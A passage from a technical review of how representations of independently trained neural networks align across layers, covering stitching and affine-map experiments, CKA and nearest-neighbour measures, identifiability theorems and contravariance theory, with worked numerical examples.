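These maps connect hidden states about 44% of the way through each model, a depth that Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance. They tried ten depths only when comparing probing and steering within each model. Their results therefore show that useful affine maps exist near the middle of unrelated models, but not whether maps at other depths would be better.

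### Alignment in the last layers

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, looked mainly at the other end of the network. They first compared embedding models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Cohere. Linear CKA between the models' vectors for the same texts ranged from 0.595 to 0.881. They don't give a chance level for these scores. With the 2,000 test texts they used, chance would be about 0.43 for vectors with 1,536 independent, equally variable units, and probably lower for real embeddings.

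The fitted maps are better evidence. When a linear classifier trained on one model's vectors was given translated vectors from another model, its accuracy fell by a median of about 0.5 percentage points, and by 5.8 at most, over 16 combinations of models and tasks. Accuracy depended a good deal on the text used to fit the map. On a task that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories, maps fitted on the task's own texts kept accuracy close to 99%, but maps fitted only on general text gave 54 to 80%.

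Gorbett and Jana then translated the final hidden states of chat models and passed them to another model's output head, the unembedding matrix that turns a hidden state into scores for the next token. Some combinations produced coherent text. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters each, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically.

On 100 multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 70% right with its own output head and 68% with Llama-3-8B's. Llama got 58% right with its own head and 48% with Qwen's. Gorbett and Jana stress that transfer works better from stronger models to weaker ones. Much of that difference reflects the ability of the model that supplies the hidden states, because that model does all the computation except the last step.

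They also compared depths in the same Qwen and Llama models by fitting a map at each depth on 1.55 million pairs of tokens and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

| Depth | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter, half and three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear alignment exists only in the last one or two layers, but their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. As they describe it, the translated states from every depth go straight to the receiver's output head, skipping its remaining layers. Even a perfect map from the middle of Qwen to the middle of Llama would therefore give Llama's head a half-processed state. Llama's own middle-layer states might fail the same test, and the experiment has no control that checks this.

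They add that the maps fit the training pairs to machine precision at every depth. This probably describes how accurately the computer solved the least-squares equations. It can't be the ordinary prediction error, because a map with about 4,000 weights for each output can't match 1.55 million pairs exactly unless the relation is perfectly linear. The held-out R² at each depth would have been much more informative.

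Other results also count against the conclusion. Chen and colleagues did run the receiver's remaining layers when they stitched GPT-2 models together around the middle, and the penalty was moderate. Those models belong to one family, but Sadeghi and Becker's maps connect the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models closely related to the ones that Gorbett and Jana used. The depth comparison does show that the output head can use translated states from the last layer or two. Measuring how well the middle layers align by comparison would require fitting a map at every depth and running the receiver's remaining layers each time.

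## Why alignment changes with depth

Studies disagree about the depth at which networks align best, even when the networks are similar. These are the main results so far:

| Study | Networks | Map or score | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenc and Vedaldi | AlexNet and close relatives | Linear map trained on labels | conv1 | conv5 and later |
| Li and colleagues | Two AlexNets | One-to-one matching | conv1 | conv4 |
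| Mehrer and colleagues | AlexNets | Correlation of distances | Early layers | fc6 |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Small convolutional networks | CKA | Early layers | Later layers |
| Kapoor and colleagues | ResNets and VGGs | Linear, rotation and one-to-one | Earliest layers | Deeper layers |
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNets and others | Linear map trained on labels | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
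| Cheng and colleagues | Five language models | Information imbalance | Dimension peak, usually before or near the middle | Mostly outside the peak |
| Wolfram and Schein | 24 language models | Mutual 10-NN | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| *Semantic Convergence* | Two Gemma-2 models | SVCCA on matched features | Near the middle | Both ends |
| Herbst and colleagues | A text generator and an embedding model | Mutual 10-NN | Early to middle layers | Later layers |
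| Gorbett and Jana | A Qwen and a Llama model | Affine map into the output head | Last one or two layers | All earlier depths tested |

Independently trained image classifiers usually have the most similar representations in layers near the input. Similarity peaks in the middle layers only for language models, and only in some comparisons. Several mechanisms could produce these patterns, as could the choice of similarity measure.

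### Shared inputs and shared tasks

The most familiar explanation is that similar data make early layers alike and a similar task makes late layers alike. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues point out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn first-layer filters that detect edges at various angles (Gabor filters) or blobs of colour. This happens with or without labels, and so reliably that researchers suspect a software bug when they get anything else. At the output layer, a classifier has one unit for each category, so two accurate classifiers with the same categories must have similar outputs.

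Shared data and a shared task should make two networks agree closely near the input and output, and less in between. Mehrer and colleagues' AlexNets fit this pattern, with consistency lowest at fc6 and recovering before the output. In Kapoor and colleagues' networks, alignment instead fell with depth. One reason may be that classification only loosely constrains how a network arranges images within each category. A peak in the middle layers of language models needs a different explanation, because shared inputs and tasks should make the first and last layers the most alike.

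Some early agreement also has nothing to do with learning, since even two untrained first layers can be fairly similar. One way to isolate the effect of training is to subtract the score for two untrained networks, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Layer | Two trained networks | Two untrained networks | Difference | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 75% |
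| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |

The trained networks agree most at layer 1, but their gain over the starting score is largest at layer 3. Subtraction puts layer 1 at a disadvantage, though, because a score that starts at 0.80 can rise by at most 0.20. The last column divides each gain by the largest possible gain, and the result is again highest at layer 1. A middle peak that appears only after subtraction may therefore depend on how the gain is calculated.

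Bansal and colleagues' untrained senders provide a baseline of this kind. They failed only in the later layers, so training makes the most difference there, even though results for trained networks barely change with depth. Near the output, this difference probably exaggerates how much the networks share, because a map trained on labels can succeed just by relabelling clusters.

Early layers learn something that random filters lack. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first layers of an AlexNet at random weights and trained the rest on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. The network with three random layers failed to converge, so better training settings might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

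### Units that only work together

Yosinski and colleagues' main experiment suggests another reason for low agreement in the middle. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two sets, A and B, with 500 categories and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each set. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they did the following:

1. Copy the first n layers of the network trained on B and freeze them.
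2. Give all the layers above new random weights.
3. Train these upper layers on B again.

In "How transferable are features in deep neural networks?", a "selffer" network keeps the lower layers of a network trained on task B, frozen, and trains new upper layers on B. A transfer network is the same except that its frozen layers come from a network trained on task A. The selffer network is the control. It could in principle do as well as the original B network, because the original upper layers would fit its frozen layers exactly.

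The original networks had a top-1 accuracy of 62.5% on their 500 categories. The new networks compared with them as follows:

| Frozen layers | Selffer network | Transfer network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | As accurate as the original | Almost as accurate |
| 3 | Less accurate | Slightly less accurate |
| 4 or 5 | Least accurate | Clearly less accurate, mostly because of the cut |
| 6 or 7 | Nearly as accurate | Clearly less accurate, mostly because the features suit A |

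When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train too, the drop in performance in the selffer networks disappeared. They concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network contain "fragile co-adapted features", which develop together and can't be relearned by the upper layers alone.

Results from the transfer networks also support the idea that late layers depend on the task. At the last layer tested, accuracy had fallen by 8% when A and B were random sets of categories, and by 25% when A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones.

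Li and colleagues suggested that co-adaptation might be related to their own low point at conv4. Suppose one network has conv4 units for whole wheels, which its conv5 combines into cars. Another has separate conv4 units for the left and right halves of wheels, which its conv5 combines differently. Both networks recognise cars, but their conv4 units don't match. New upper layers trained on top of either conv4 might also fail to learn how to combine its units correctly. There may be fewer useful ways to divide features among units near the input, and there is less left to relearn near the output.

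Brown and colleagues' experiment with copied first blocks gives the co-adaptation explanation some support, because it showed that the units a layer develops depend on the units below it. But two other results limit how much co-adaptation can explain. One-to-one matching was already clearly worse at conv2, where the selffer networks lost no accuracy. And when Lenc and Vedaldi joined two ImageNet-trained networks at conv4, the penalty was only about one point after subtracting the loss from stitching itself. If each network's upper layers could work only with its own lower layers, a linear map shouldn't have been able to connect the two networks. Co-adaptation may therefore help explain why single units don't match, but it doesn't show that the two layers contain different information.

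The selffer result also depends partly on how Yosinski and colleagues trained the networks. They used one training procedure, and other settings might have recovered more of the lost accuracy. Each network took 9.5 days to train on a graphics processor, so they had only a few for each depth.

### Different vocabularies at the two ends

A language model's first layer receives tokens from the model's own vocabulary, and its last layer scores the tokens in that vocabulary. If one model's vocabulary has "Paris" as a single token and another's splits it in two, their first layers receive different inputs and their last layers have to predict different tokens. Their middle layers could still represent the same idea. If this explanation is right, alignment should peak in the middle layers for models with different vocabularies, but not necessarily for models that share one.

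Much of the evidence is correlational. Gorbett and Jana's combined models produced better text when the two tokenizers were more alike. But models with similar tokenizers often come from the same developer and may have similar training data, which could also make their last layers compatible.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which multilingual models represented different languages more and more similarly until about three quarters of the way through their layers, and less similarly after that. This fits the idea that the first and last layers deal with particular words and the middle layers with meaning. But the study compared languages within single models, so it doesn't show that two separate models agree most in the middle.

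Cheng and colleagues' evidence on the content of the middle layers is also correlational. Texts that are nearest neighbours at the peak, the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension, tend to be far apart in the first layer. Classifiers that detect particular words become somewhat more accurate again after the peak, probably because the model is preparing to predict the next word. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments reach nearly their best accuracy within the peak.

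Cheng and colleagues intervened by shuffling texts and using untrained models. These experiments showed what the peak depends on, but they didn't test whether high dimension makes two models agree. That would require changing a layer's dimension and measuring the effect on agreement. Cheng and colleagues leave experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension to future work.

Wolfram and Schein's test with random strings is more direct evidence about agreement, because they changed the input and measured the similarity between models. The test shows that agreement in the middle layers depends on meaningful content, but not that the middle layers agree more than other layers on ordinary text. Their flat curves on web text, for models from five developers, are the strongest evidence against the vocabulary explanation, at least for agreement on nearest neighbours. A better test would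 be to train several models that differ only in their tokenizers and see whether their first and last layers become less alike.

### Why equal predictions align the last layer

There is also a mathematical reason to expect good alignment at the end of a network. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models always make the same predictions, a linear map connects their last hidden layers, provided that the models meet certain conditions. Their theorem covers models that calculate probabilities as

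p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Here f(x) is the last hidden layer, with M units, and g(y) is a vector for the answer y. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token and g(y) is that token's unembedding vector. Most classifiers have the same form.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose two possible answers, a and b, and divide the probability of a by that of b. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)).
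2. If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then f′(x)ᵀ(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)).
3. Repeat this for M pairs of answers and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input, so it is a linear map.

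For example, suppose each model has two hidden units and there are three possible answers. The columns of L are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the columns of L′ are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Equal predictions then require 2f′₁ = f₁ and f′₁ + f′₂ = f₂. So f′₁ = f₁/2 and f′₂ = f₂ − f₁/2, however different the models' earlier layers are.

The matrices can only be invertible if there are at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models usually meet this condition. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 units in its last hidden layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. AlexNet doesn't meet it, because it has 4,096 units in fc7 and only 1,000 categories. In that case, the same argument determines at most 999 directions and leaves the rest unconstrained. For CIFAR-10, the maximum is nine, which is close to the roughly ten well-matched directions that Kornblith and colleagues found in a 64-unit last layer. This limit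 may be why classifiers can agree on categories but differ in how they represent individual images.

Roeder and colleagues then tested how closely trained models approach this ideal. In small networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10, the last layers became more linearly similar with more training, more data and more hidden units. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and used SVCCA to compare the models at the last hidden layer and three earlier layers. The models were much more similar at the last layer than at the earlier ones.

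This conflicts less than it seems to with the middle peak that different vocabularies should produce. The theorem requires both models to choose from the same answers, so it doesn't apply to models with different vocabularies. The GPT-2 models all share one vocabulary. Alignment could therefore peak at the last layer within one family and in the middle layers between families.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether earlier layers align better or worse than the last one, because equal outputs don't determine the earlier layers. Even the GPT-2 comparison doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, since the four models differ in width and in how well they predict text. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) requires only a match within some error ε instead of an exact match. It also shows that independent component analysis, a method that looks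 for statistically independent directions, can resolve the remaining ambiguity except for the order and signs of the directions. Its experiments with published pretrained models suggest that this works in practice too.

### Noise and the amount of data

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the agreement between two very simple networks. Each has one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. The training labels follow a fixed linear rule with random noise added,

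y = w·x + ε,

and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the weights in w divided by the variance of the noise ε. The two networks train on separate sets of n examples, and each input x has d numbers. With α = n/d, the correlation between their hidden representations is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

The formula gives these correlations:

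| Examples per input dimension (α) | SNR = 1 | SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always increases agreement, but more data can reduce it. The correlation is zero at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including its noise. Fitting the noise exactly requires very large weights in directions along which the inputs hardly vary. The two networks fit different noise, so these weights are unrelated.

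The derivation assumes that training starts from small weights and reaches the lowest possible loss, that the hidden layer responds to a single direction in the input, and that both training sets vary along the same directions. Simulated linear networks still matched the formula well. Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in networks with ReLUs and in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels randomised. However, agreement in the ReLU networks didn't fall to zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they compared only the layer before the output, and both networks started from the same weights.

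The formula includes neither depth nor width, as Umar and Laio acknowledge, so it doesn't predict how alignment changes with depth. It would need a further assumption to do so, such as that label noise mainly affects the later layers. That assumption fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that shuffling the labels reduced agreement in the later layers but not in the early ones. The amount of data may matter more in the middle layers, because Bansal and colleagues found that these needed the most data to work well in another network. But their experiment measured how useful the layers were, not how closely two networks agreed.

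### Contravariance theory

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) presents a theory that connects one layer to the next. It starts from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size has to do it, so two networks that succeed should be alike. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish weak alignment, in which an affine map turns one network's values before the nonlinearity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which the individual units correspond, apart from their scale.

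Their first theorem shows that if two networks have weak alignment at two neighbouring layers, the units used in the earlier layer must match. In a ReLU network, a unit is used if its pre-activation is negative for some of the task's inputs and positive for others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. The slope of the next layer's response changes abruptly where such a unit switches on.

Suppose network A's units have the values z₁ and z₂ before the ReLU, and network B's have z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map relates the two layers perfectly. But the ReLU creates creases in A's outputs where z₁ or z₂ is zero, and in B's where z₁ = z₂ or z₁ = −z₂. An affine map can't move or smooth out a crease, so the layers after the ReLU can't also be weakly aligned.

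The share of matching units must be at least m/d, where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the fewest units a network of that design could use and still reach the same loss. If it needs at least 60 of 100 units, at least 60% must match. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often moderate or high in real networks, but they don't measure it.

A second result, which they call zippering, works backwards from the output. Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and that no layer has redundant units. Then, except for special combinations of weights that have zero probability if weights are chosen at random, the units match in every earlier layer too. If the last layers match only approximately, the share of units that match in an earlier layer is at least

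1 − e² ΠL² / ((1 − θ)² d),

where e is the error at the last layer and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. There is one L for each layer in between, which limits how much the error can grow when going back through that layer, and ΠL² is the product of their squares.

For example, if each layer has 100 units, e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and every L is 2, the formula guarantees that 96% of units match one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back, but gives no guarantee four layers back.

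The exact theorem predicts perfect matches at every depth, while the approximate one can give weaker guarantees further from the output. In image classifiers, the first layers usually align best. The approximate theorem allows this, because true agreement can exceed the guaranteed minimum, but it doesn't explain it or predict a peak in the middle layers. The poor matches at conv4 could mean that the task needs only a small share of the units there, or that small differences grow a lot when traced back from the output. Researchers could in principle measure both, but until they do, the theory is compatible with many depth profiles.

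The assumption that layers have no redundant units is probably the least realistic. Theiss and colleagues showed that networks with more units than they need can compute the same function with very different geometry. Yamins and Nayebi also say that researchers still need to test whether training tends to produce the special combinations of weights that the theorem excludes.

In transformers, the theory predicts that attention heads and feed-forward hidden units will match across networks. It predicts only weak alignment in the residual stream, because individual coordinates there have no special role. Most layer-by-layer studies of language models use the residual stream, so they can test whether linear maps work at different depths but not whether the predicted units match.

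### How the measure can create or remove a peak

Width alone can make similarity scores peak in the middle layers, because linear CKA rises with width even between unrelated layers of noise. If two networks of unrelated noise each have five successive layers with 100, 400, 1,000, 400 and 100 units, the expected scores between corresponding layers are 0.09, 0.29, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.09 with 1,000 inputs. Calibrating against shuffled inputs would remove this peak.

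How alignment appears to change with depth can also depend on which maps are allowed between layers. Suppose that the first and last layers of two networks contain the same units in different orders, but each unit in one network's middle layer is an equal mixture of four uncorrelated units in the other's. The best one-to-one correlations are then 1 in the first and last layers and 0.5 in the middle, while a rotation scores 1 at all three depths. If the mixing occurred in the first and last layers instead, one-to-one matching would peak in the middle, but a rotation would still score 1 at all three depths.

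Results can differ within a single layer. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce measurements by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to predict the activations of one AlexNet-like network from those of another trained from a different initialization. The predictions were good before each ReLU, clearly worse after it, and good again after the next layer's linear step. Lenc and Vedaldi recorded activations before the ReLU, while Li and colleagues recorded them after it. This may partly explain why the early studies gave such different impressions of the deeper convolutional layers.

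Similarity scores also depend on whether close or distant pairs of inputs count more. Wu and Khosla illustrate this with 20 artificial points in five classes. In one case, the two representations arrange the points within each class identically but put the classes in different places. A score based on nearest neighbours is 1.00, while one based on all pairs is 0.14. In the other case, the classes are in the same places but the points within each class are shuffled. The nearest-neighbour score is −0.16 and the all-pairs score is 0.93. If two models' middle layers resembled the first case and their late layers the second, agreement would peak in the middle by the nearest-neighbour score and near the end by the all-pairs score.

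In language models, how alignment changes with depth also depends on which tokens the activations come from. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the language model Qwen3-14B with the vision model DINOv2. The two models agreed most in Qwen's intermediate layers when the activations came from prompt tokens, but Qwen's late layers also agreed well with DINOv2 when the activations came from tokens Qwen had generated. Studies that compare two language models also usually take activations from text given to the models, so the models' late layers might agree more on text they generate.
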